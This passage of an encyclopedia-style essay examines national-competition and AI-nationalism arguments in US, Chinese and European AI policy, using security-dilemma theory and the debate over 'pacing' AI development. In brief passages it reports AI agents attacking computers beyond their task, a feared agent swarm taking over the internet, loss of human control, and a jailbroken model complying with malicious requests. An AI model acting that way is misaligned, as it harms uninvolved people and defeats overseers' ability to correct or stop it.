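# Nationalism and national-competition arguments in AI strategy

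## Nationalism, national rivalry and AI policy

Governments decide how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI), and how much to rely on it, partly based on what other governments do. A national-competition argument is the claim that a country must build, deploy or defer to AI quickly because a rival will otherwise gain power over that country. In the best-known version, the country is the United States and the rival is China. These two are the main competitors in the AI race, the competition to have the most capable or most widely used AI.

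In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed the call. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, then said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, relays these remarks from a Reuters report.

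Other American politicians have used the same rivalry to justify different policies, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the use of AI in a variety of military systems and accepted "imperfect alignment" between people and AI as a smaller risk than moving slowly. Senator Ted Cruz cited the race as a reason not to burden AI developers with rules.

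### The argument in premises

Politicians seldom state the whole argument. In full it runs:

1. The rival country is racing to build and use the most capable AI.
2. A lead in AI gives its holder lasting power over other countries.
3. The rival's lead would be worse than the risks of haste.
4. Restraint would cost our own country the lead.

Therefore our country should move fast.

Johnson's remark expresses only premise 4, while Vance's warning mostly expresses premises 2 and 3. The rhetoric tends to focus on premise 3, but premise 4 matters just as much, because even if defeat by a rival would be far worse than an accident, haste can be a mistake if holding back would hardly change who leads.

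Premise 2 has a strong and a moderate version. In the strong version, the leader reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks) and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The moderate version rests on economic history. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), notes that Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1790 and 62 percent in 1900, while China's share fell from about a third to 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. A technological lead can therefore turn into domination, but Europe's did so through a century of using new machinery across whole economies. This history supports wide adoption more than it supports having the best model a few months early.

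Some evidence on premise 1 comes from China itself. At a Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, answered the American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount", according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But Gao favoured restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, and other speakers saw room for cooperation on safety. Premise 1 is often stated as if refusing to slow down were the same as seeking dominance, which goes further.

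The main positions in the debate differ in which of the four premises they reject. People who want to move fast accept all four. People who would keep a lead and use it to allow time for safety work reject premise 4 as an all-or-nothing claim, because a country that is ahead can slow down by as much as its lead without falling behind. People who give priority to preventing great-power war (direct war between two or more of the world's militarily strongest states) reject premise 3, because they count a war that the race might cause among the risks of haste. People who think the race is a story promoted by those who gain from it reject premise 1, or at least think it involves threat inflation, which means presenting a rival as stronger or more hostile than the evidence shows.

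Premise 4 is also the least settled part of the present American argument. Amodei argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but wrote that US companies' lead over China limits how much pacing is possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, keeping a lead for safety's sake in practice means moving fast. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the premise directly, arguing that Chinese companies make part of their progress by following American ones.

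### Nationalism, patriotism and national interest

A person can accept all four premises without being a nationalist. Nationalism is the belief that a nation should govern itself and that its members owe it their first political loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* breaks the idea into three beliefs: nations are real and valuable, their members owe one another duties they do not owe to people in general, and nations have a claim to determine their own affairs. None of this implies that one nation should dominate the rest.

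Patriotism is love of one's country, identification with it, and special concern for its well-being. It is older than nationalism and involves fewer political commitments. A patriot can believe that foreigners, or a king by divine right, would govern the country best, a belief incompatible with the nationalist view that political authority comes from the nation.

In 1945, George Orwell distinguished patriotism from nationalism differently. He described patriotism as a defensive devotion to a place and a way of life that one does not wish to force on others, and nationalism as inseparable from the desire for power. The distinction is popular but easy to abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) observes of similar everyday usage that people usually call their own side patriots and the other side nationalists. An American who calls the American lead in AI defensive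 and the Chinese effort a grab for power may be right, but the choice of words is not evidence for the claim.

A more useful test is whether people grant others what they claim for themselves and avoid seriously harming outsiders. Both nationalists and patriots can pass or fail it. For example, a government passes if it builds its own AI and accepts that its neighbours will do the same.

National interest is also distinct from nationalism. Any state has reason to care whether its people are safe and prosperous, and old dynastic empires feared their neighbours without any idea of a self-governing nation. An appeal to security is therefore nationalist only when it depends on the nation's own standing or self-rule. Amodei, for instance, writes that democracies should keep a lead over autocracies. This is a claim about kinds of government, and by the same reasoning a lead held by another democracy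 would be enough. Vance's word "enslaved" is closer to nationalism because it evokes the loss of self-rule. Classifying either argument as nationalist or not doesn't settle whether the danger it describes is real.

### Techno-nationalism and AI nationalism

Techno-nationalism is the belief that a nation's security and prosperity depend on controlling key technologies itself, and that the state should therefore develop them at home and keep them from rivals. AI nationalism is techno-nationalism applied to AI, the belief that a nation should develop and control its own AI to advance its interests.

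The British technology investor Ian Hogarth popularised the term "AI nationalism" with a 2018 essay of the same name. Hogarth predicted that machine learning would disrupt both economies and armies, and that the instability would force governments to act. The essay lists measures they could take, roughly from the most to the least common at the time: funding research, setting favourable standards, subsidising venture capital, investing in companies, buying from them, blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships, and nationalising companies. Hogarth expected the measures towards the end of the list to become much more common. The central example was DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and even whether it should reverse it.

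Hogarth predicted AI nationalism but did not endorse it. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and wanted AI to eventually become a global public good, under something like a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. Until then, he recommended a defensive "AI Patriotism" to smaller countries, because he thought a stronger Britain, Canada or South Korea would make later sharing more likely. A country can therefore pursue AI nationalism without accepting the national-competition argument. It may want its own AI companies in order to tax them, or to avoid dependence on foreign ones, without trying to beat anyone to superintelligence.

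They still often appear together. Hogarth quotes notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for a US Senate hearing. In case he was asked about breaking up the company, the notes included the reply that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Kerry Mackereth, in a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, went further than Hogarth and identified AI nationalism chiefly with talk of an arms race that one side must win. The institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) surveyed national AI policies and found that they had largely reinforced the idea of AI as a sector worthy of government strategy and spending.

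### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Hogarth used "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech for a competition in which the value of what one side builds depends partly on its strength relative to the other. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that the overall AI competition is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They also tend to agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

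Scharre argues that US military spending on AI is too small to meet the definition of an arms race. Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races, defined one in 1979 as simultaneous and abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rival states. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 to 25. The US Department of Defense spent about $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, out of a budget of over $700 billion. Doubling that would have raised the budget by about 0.7 percent, far below Wallace's threshold. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1 percent and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition", won by the side whose organisations learn to use the technology.

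One reply is that military budgets are the wrong measure if civilian AI turns readily into military power, as premise 2 implies, because private companies do most of the spending. Scharre accepts that including private money would make the total larger, but most of it does not go into weapons. *AI and Arms Races*, from the transatlantic affairs think tank CEPA, adds that profit drives the leading companies and that nobody agrees on what would count as winning, so selective statistics can support almost any story. The objection to the term "arms race" seems right for AI as a whole, but it does little to show that the rivalry is safe. Scharre does not think it is, because the mere belief in a race can lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

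### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" for military AI, meaning a situation in which steps one state takes to defend itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The standard account is political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid German coasts, stop German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already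 were.

The underlying problem is that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. Goodwill alone does not solve this, because a government that trusts its neighbour today cannot be sure of that neighbour's next government or bind its own successors. So it arms itself, but the weapons that protect it can also threaten other states, which arm in turn and begin to see it as hostile.

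How bad this gets depends on what each side wants most. Jervis compares two standard games, in which 1 is a state's favourite outcome and 4 its least favourite:

| Outcome for a state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It arms, the other holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both sides arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the other arms | 4 | 4 |

In a Stag Hunt, a government arms only if it fears the other side will. In a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, arming is the better choice whatever the other side does, though restraint can be rational if the game repeats indefinitely. A government that would use a lead in AI to dominate is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while one that wants the lead only so that nobody else has it may be in a Stag Hunt.

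People can also reach the wrong answer by leaving out an outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considered a British railway alone, a Russian railway alone, and both. If both countries built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but a Russian railway alone would be much worse, so the memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the case in which neither country built. The four premises of the national-competition argument have the same gap, since they take the rival's speed as fixed.

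Jervis thought that fear of being the only one to hold back drives the dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive a rival's gain can wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe enough even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while advocates predicted near-certain catastrophe if it did. Premise 2 plays the same role in the AI debate as the advocates' prediction, because the more lasting the power that a lead confers, the more dangerous it is for any country to wait.

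Competing may still be sensible. Charles Glaser, as Scharre notes, argued that arming can be rational even when the rival will respond, and that making a rival less secure sometimes strengthens deterrence. But the security dilemma can lead states to an outcome none of them wanted, because each state that automates to keep up gives the others a reason to do the same. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its rivals let machines make decisions and the machines proved faster, even when their decisions were bad.

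### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Whether a country should respond to a rival with firmness or reassurance depends on which of two dangers it faces. Jervis described both, and a MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarises them. In the spiral model, a state arms itself or threatens or punishes another in the hope of better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. Two sides with minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions in the same hope, but the other takes them for weakness, demands more, dismisses later warnings and may attack.

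In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) links the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, but warns that neither war fits its model closely. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model because it explains how states with compatible goals can still end up fighting. Applied to AI, the spiral model implies that an American sprint combined with export controls would confirm Chinese fears and speed up Chinese work. The deterrence model implies that an American slowdown would encourage China to press its advantage.

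Jervis argued that the two camps' underlying disagreement is about the rival's intentions. States overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, because leaders assume that others can see their own peaceful motives. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Chinese border in Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was confident that China understood it was not under threat, but China intervened. Jervis also quotes the later defence official Richard Perle, who reasoned that an arms build-up when Soviet intentions were uncertain could at worst waste money. This reasoning fails if the build-up makes the other side more hostile, and the argument for rushing AI development as mere insurance fails in the same way.

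It is just as possible to mistake a real conflict of aims for a spiral. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s in what looked like a spiral, but on Jervis's reading the two countries' aims in China were incompatible and each preferred war to giving way. Conduct does not reveal motive either, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss (Jervis 2001, *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*). Historians with open archives still disagree about motives in 1914. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes read both Amodei's call to slow down and the official refusal as plans to contain China. The spiral model predicts this reading, but a state-run newspaper would print it whether or not Chinese leaders were afraid.

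Jervis advised states that do not know a rival's intentions to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if they guess wrong, which means combining firmness with reassurance. The MIT handout adds that concessions are more dangerous when what is conceded is cumulative, meaning the rival can use it to take more. If premise 2 is true, a lead in AI is cumulative in this way. A harder case is what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma, where both sides would settle for safety but neither can have it. Two states that feel secure only with the larger army cannot both be secure, however honest they are. Amodei's advice to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" would put the United States and China in much the same position if Chinese leaders took the same view of their own lead.

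## The case for moving fast to beat a rival

The US government's official position is that the country should move fast on AI to beat its rivals. On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post that Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reproduces in full. The arguments for this position concern military power, economic growth, standards and what happens when only one side holds back. They differ in strength, and they don't all support the same kind of speed.

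### How it became American policy

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". In the letter introducing the commission's final report, the chair and vice chair borrow a dilemma from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, in which leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. In its *Final Report Executive Summary*, the commission therefore urged the government to field AI systems at once and invest substantially more in them. Kissinger's dilemma is a good reason not to wait for complete evidence, but it doesn't show which early action to take, and it supports early safety rules just as well.

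By February 2025 the emphasis had moved from preparation to deregulation. Vice President Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting of governments and companies, that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He predicted that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also had a reason unrelated to China for distrusting safety rules. Large companies often ask for regulation, and he suspected that it protects them from smaller competitors. The two arguments support each other, because if rules mainly shield established companies, the country can move faster by dropping them and the public loses little.

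The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. Axios (2025) described the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants in the name of global competition.

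Trump restated the case in September 2026, the day after Amodei's call for pacing. In the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he says the United States is leading China and that he wants to keep it that way. On 14 September, in posts included in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

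A week later, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would not join global regulation of AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. At the same session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for talks between the United States and China like those between Washington and Moscow at the height of the Cold War, according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*.

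### Military power and economic growth

Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as saying that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power.

The military argument is that AI can improve most of what armed forces do, from sifting intelligence to office work, so a force that adopts it late falls behind in many areas at once. Under the Action Plan, the Defense Department is to list the tasks it most wants to automate. Once AI performs one of them successfully, the department should move that task to AI permanently as soon as practicable. The department is also to arrange priority access to cloud companies' computers in a national emergency. People who hold this position therefore care about civilian data centres, because a country that builds many of them in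 peacetime has computing power it can redirect in a war. The argument does not establish that commanders should let AI make their decisions.

The economic argument is broader, because a rich country can pay for a strong army and much else. In the plan, Trump's officials predict that AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time. Small differences in growth compound. If two equal economies grow at 2 and 3 percent a year, the faster one is about a third larger after 30 years. A government that expected AI to cause such a difference would have good reason to worry about having the slower economy.

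But this argument depends on a lasting difference in growth, which a short delay does not produce. If both economies grow at 3 percent and one runs six months behind the other, it stays about 1.5 percent smaller. For the argument to hold, the lead has to widen over time, perhaps because better AI speeds up the invention of still better AI, or because early customers stay with their first supplier. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, agrees that AI's economic effects will help define the global balance of power, but adds that the United States and China, which lead in frontier models (the most capable AI models), will not necessarily gain the most.

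### Standards and values

Early customers may well stay with their first supplier, because a hospital or ministry that builds its systems on one country's chips, models and software has to pay to change them later. If enough buyers choose the same supplier, its formats and rules become the standard for everyone. The White House therefore wants to export the "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Its AI Action Plan warns that these countries will turn to America's rivals if the United States fails to meet their demand.

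In Paris, Vance compared AI to the cheap security cameras and 5G equipment that authoritarian governments subsidise and export. He said that buying from such a government means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wants to control the nation's information systems.

Some supporters think the United States is already losing the race in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, points to such models, including China's Qwen, which had three billion downloads in six months. Leavy argues that Amodei's proposals would make it nearly impossible for American companies to release open-weight models, because someone would have to remain in charge of each model and be able to withdraw it. Nobody can recall a model that strangers have already copied. The restriction on releases is a real drawback of the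 proposals, but the inability to recall a model would also make a dangerous one hard to deal with.

The argument from values is about how people will use AI. NSCAI called the rivalry a values competition and described China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as "a chilling precedent" (quoted in *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era*, 2021). People who live under such surveillance have good reason to care which government's technology spreads, even if neither country gains a decisive strategic advantage. But the argument depends on how the leading country behaves. The White House plan would have officials examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and would limit federal contracts to developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". A foreign buyer might worry about who in Washington decides what counts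 as bias.

### Use as well as invention

Much of the plan is about using AI rather than inventing it. It describes slow adoption as the main bottleneck, particularly in large organisations and in fields such as health care, and attributes this to distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It proposes a "try-first" culture, supported by places where companies can test AI quickly under a regulator's supervision. It also calls for regular comparisons of how far American and rival security agencies have adopted AI. This is close to Scharre's idea of an adoption competition.

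China's government has similar aims. According to the think tank Brookings, its 2017 national AI plan and later "AI Plus" initiative are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, medicine, research, education and government services. An American who believes the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely can therefore fear losing even while American models are the best.

This version of the argument fits Europe's industrial rise, but it is compatible with a pause. A country could slow the training of new models for some months while its hospitals and factories learned to use the existing ones. Supporters can answer that training and adoption are hard to separate, since customers fund the research and often adopt AI because a new model can do something the last one could not. This answer is plausible for a long pause but less so for a short one.

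The disagreement is partly about whether the race has a finish line. NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) denied that competition over AI was like the space race to the moon. Four years later the Action Plan made that comparison, promising that the United States would win this race just as it won that one. Trump has since said that there will be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place, in remarks quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy that also wants to put America first in AI, calls the race a marathon and not a sprint. If there is a finish line, such as the first superintelligence, a few months could decide the outcome, but in a longer competition a country can slow down when development becomes dangerous without losing the race.

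A government that believed the race had a literal finish line might also take over the AI companies and run one secret national project. Most people who want to move fast reject this. The Action Plan leaves innovation to private companies and makes the state responsible for removing obstacles. The economist Tyler Cowen likewise argued in 2026 for acceleration without nationalising the labs. Combining speed with private ownership makes sense if wide use matters most, because many competing companies are more likely to find and sell good uses for AI than a single secretive project.

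### When only one side holds back

This argument is most effective against proposals to slow down. If American companies stop and Chinese companies continue, dangerous AI still arrives, only later and from a different country. The risk is no smaller, and the United States is less able to defend itself or influence the rules. Trump has said that winning would itself help address the dangers of AI.

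The argument is strongest when a rival is both close behind and less careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if the United States leads at full speed, 5 percent if it leads after slowing down, and 15 percent if China leads.

| American policy | Chance that China leads | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20% | 11% |
| Slowdown, with China close behind | 80% | 13% |
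| Slowdown, with China far behind | 25% | 7.5% |

On these figures, slowing down makes the world safer as long as China's chance of leading stays below 60 percent. Supporters of speed would rightly add that Chinese leadership is bad even without a catastrophe, which lowers the threshold. But whether slowing down is better still depends on how likely China is to take the lead, which is the question behind premise 4.

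An agreement that bound both countries would avoid the problem, so advocates of moving fast need a reason to reject one. The White House plan says that many international bodies have proposed burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape those bodies' standards for facial recognition and surveillance. These complaints are about particular proposals and do not rule out a narrower agreement. The administration has sought international agreement on light regulation. Townhall reported that in August 2026 the G20 countries, including China and Russia, accepted the administration's nonbinding Carolina Principles, which advise governments to avoid new AI regulators and to reserve new rules for novel, demonstrated harms.

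### The same appeal in China and Europe

Chinese officials spoke of competition in AI well before the current American plan. The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Their usual term, though, is self-reliance. In April 2025, the official Xinhua news agency reported that Xi had told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must be self-reliant in AI and master core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software.

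American policy gives Chinese leaders a practical reason to say this. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Brookings counts them among the limits on Chinese companies' computing power. If China cannot buy the best chips, it has to make its own or go without. American officials can then cite China's effort to make them as proof of a race, much as Jervis's security dilemma would predict.

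The European Union makes its case in terms of technological sovereignty. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke at the same Paris summit as Vance and said the race for global leadership in AI was far from over. The Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025 aims, among other things, to strengthen technological sovereignty, and it encourages public bodies to buy European AI. Since American companies supply much of the AI that Europeans use, this is partly an attempt to depend less on the United States. From a European point of view, Vance's warning about foreign control of a nation's information systems also applies to American suppliers.

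The Chinese and European texts support AI nationalism more clearly than they support the whole national-competition argument.

### The reply to the charge of recklessness

The best reply to critics who say that a country in a hurry will neglect safety is that safety research is part of the race, because unreliable AI would do little to help a country win. The Action Plan concedes that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. It therefore calls for research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), on keeping AI systems under control, and on making them resistant to attack. Vance also said in Paris that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", and Speaker Johnson wants some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away".

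On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. One of them, Amodei, had called for a slowdown less than three weeks earlier. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term covers much more than AI that surpasses people. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process.

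These are sensible precautions, and companies can take them without stopping. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but a company that fears losing customers to a competitor may interpret that phrase loosely. The reply also works better for some dangers than for others. Competition rewards fixing frequent mistakes because buyers notice them, but buyers may not notice the danger in a model that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction. Preventing loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built, might take longer than the race allows.

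Several premises still need evidence. One is that China's leaders are trying to win the same race. Trump's account of Xi's attitude is hard to reconcile with Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), called for strong regulation and oversight. Supporters of speed also have to show that a lead of months becomes lasting power, and that companies under pressure would still do the safety work promised in the reply. Most importantly, they need to estimate how much a slowdown of a given length would shrink the American lead. Without that estimate, nobody can tell which row of the table describes the real choice.

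## The case for keeping a lead and spending it on safety

If being ahead in AI lets a country slow down, American companies could use part of their lead over China to make AI safe. Supporters of this position agree with advocates of speed that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous. Amodei, their best-known spokesman, even wants stricter measures against China than the Trump administration has taken.

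### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make many years of progress in one. He thought the systems would be hardest to control during that period, and that a country only two months ahead of its rival would have little time to stop and fix problems. A country with a larger lead could use some of those months for safety research when the danger was greatest. Aschenbrenner also wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better, because theft could suddenly eliminate the lead.

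Amodei was slower to conclude that the lead left room for delay. At Davos in January 2026, he said that slowing down was impossible because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed slowing down because AI had begun to do much more of the work of building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

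Amodei also thinks extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when others proposed a pause, because researchers can learn more about controlling powerful models from today's models than from the weaker ones available then. He thinks another year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His plan has three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, getting companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of development, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

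In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes a more guarded case. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, and their argument implies that the lead is worth having even if it is never used for safety. They are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They want the government to decide in advance what level of automated AI research is too dangerous, and to push companies towards safer work only if companies reach that level.

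### How a lead turns into time

In Amodei's plan, the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies are eight months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after 16 months, during which the Americans do eight months' worth of development and so gain eight months for safety work. If the Americans stopped completely, the Chinese companies would catch up after eight months, and the gain would be the same. The Americans can choose how to spread out the delay, but its total length equals their lead.

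If export controls held Chinese companies to three-quarters of full speed, those companies would need 32 months to catch up with Americans working at half speed, and the Americans would gain 16 months instead of eight. If the controls held Chinese companies to half speed, the Americans could continue at half speed indefinitely. On this view, it makes sense to slow down at home and restrict China at the same time. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies progress at the same rate whatever American companies do, which ChinaTalk disputes.

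Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the present lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that lead at about six and a half months. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as the delay Amodei later proposed. But a delay that long would use up the whole lead, and any further slowing would need China's cooperation.

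A lead could also reduce the pressure to neglect safety. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This seems plausible, though the leading American companies also compete with one another, and a larger lead over China would not reduce that competition.

### Chips, model weights and distillation

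Companies need advanced chips to train AI models and to run them for customers, and American export controls cover both the best chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The American advantage may also grow by itself, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods sooner.

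Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting American ones in foreign data centres. Renting is legal because the law covers the sale of chips, not remote access to them. Amodei wants the US government to act against both smuggling and renting. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, the second pacing essay supports three bills to tighten the controls.

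Chip controls would achieve little if a rival could copy the finished model. A rival could steal the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it behaves, and so have the model without training it. A rival could also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation produces an imperfect copy but requires only access to the stronger model, and Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get that access. Amodei's plan therefore includes tighter security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation.

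These measures are hard to carry out. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China can answer new restrictions by withholding rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres use many Chinese components. Trump has also been willing to sell China some fairly advanced Nvidia chips.

A common objection is that controls push China to build a better chip industry of its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing's large chip programmes began years before the controls, and that executives at Chinese AI companies still complain of shortages. The early start shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips in order to develop its own. For a policy meant to gain a year or two, though, the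 present shortage matters more than what Chinese factories might produce in ten years.

### Why the leader should be a democracy

In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compares very powerful AI to a country of 10 million people, each a Nobel Prize winner in every field. Whoever controlled such AI would gain in science, industry, intelligence and war, so it would matter a great deal what kind of government controlled it.

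In its paper, Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which has limited their reach, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities, and says that China has exported such tools to other autocrats. Anthropic directs its criticism at the Communist Party, not the Chinese people.

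Another argument in the case is that Chinese AI companies are less careful about safety. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. This is good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about which companies would keep control of a superintelligence. Chinese companies could also improve their testing, which would weaken this argument but not the one about repression.

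*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that even if Chinese projects avoid the risks of misalignment, weapons such as AI-driven drones could give China military dominance over democracies. In the same passage, he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

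### How large a lead is enough

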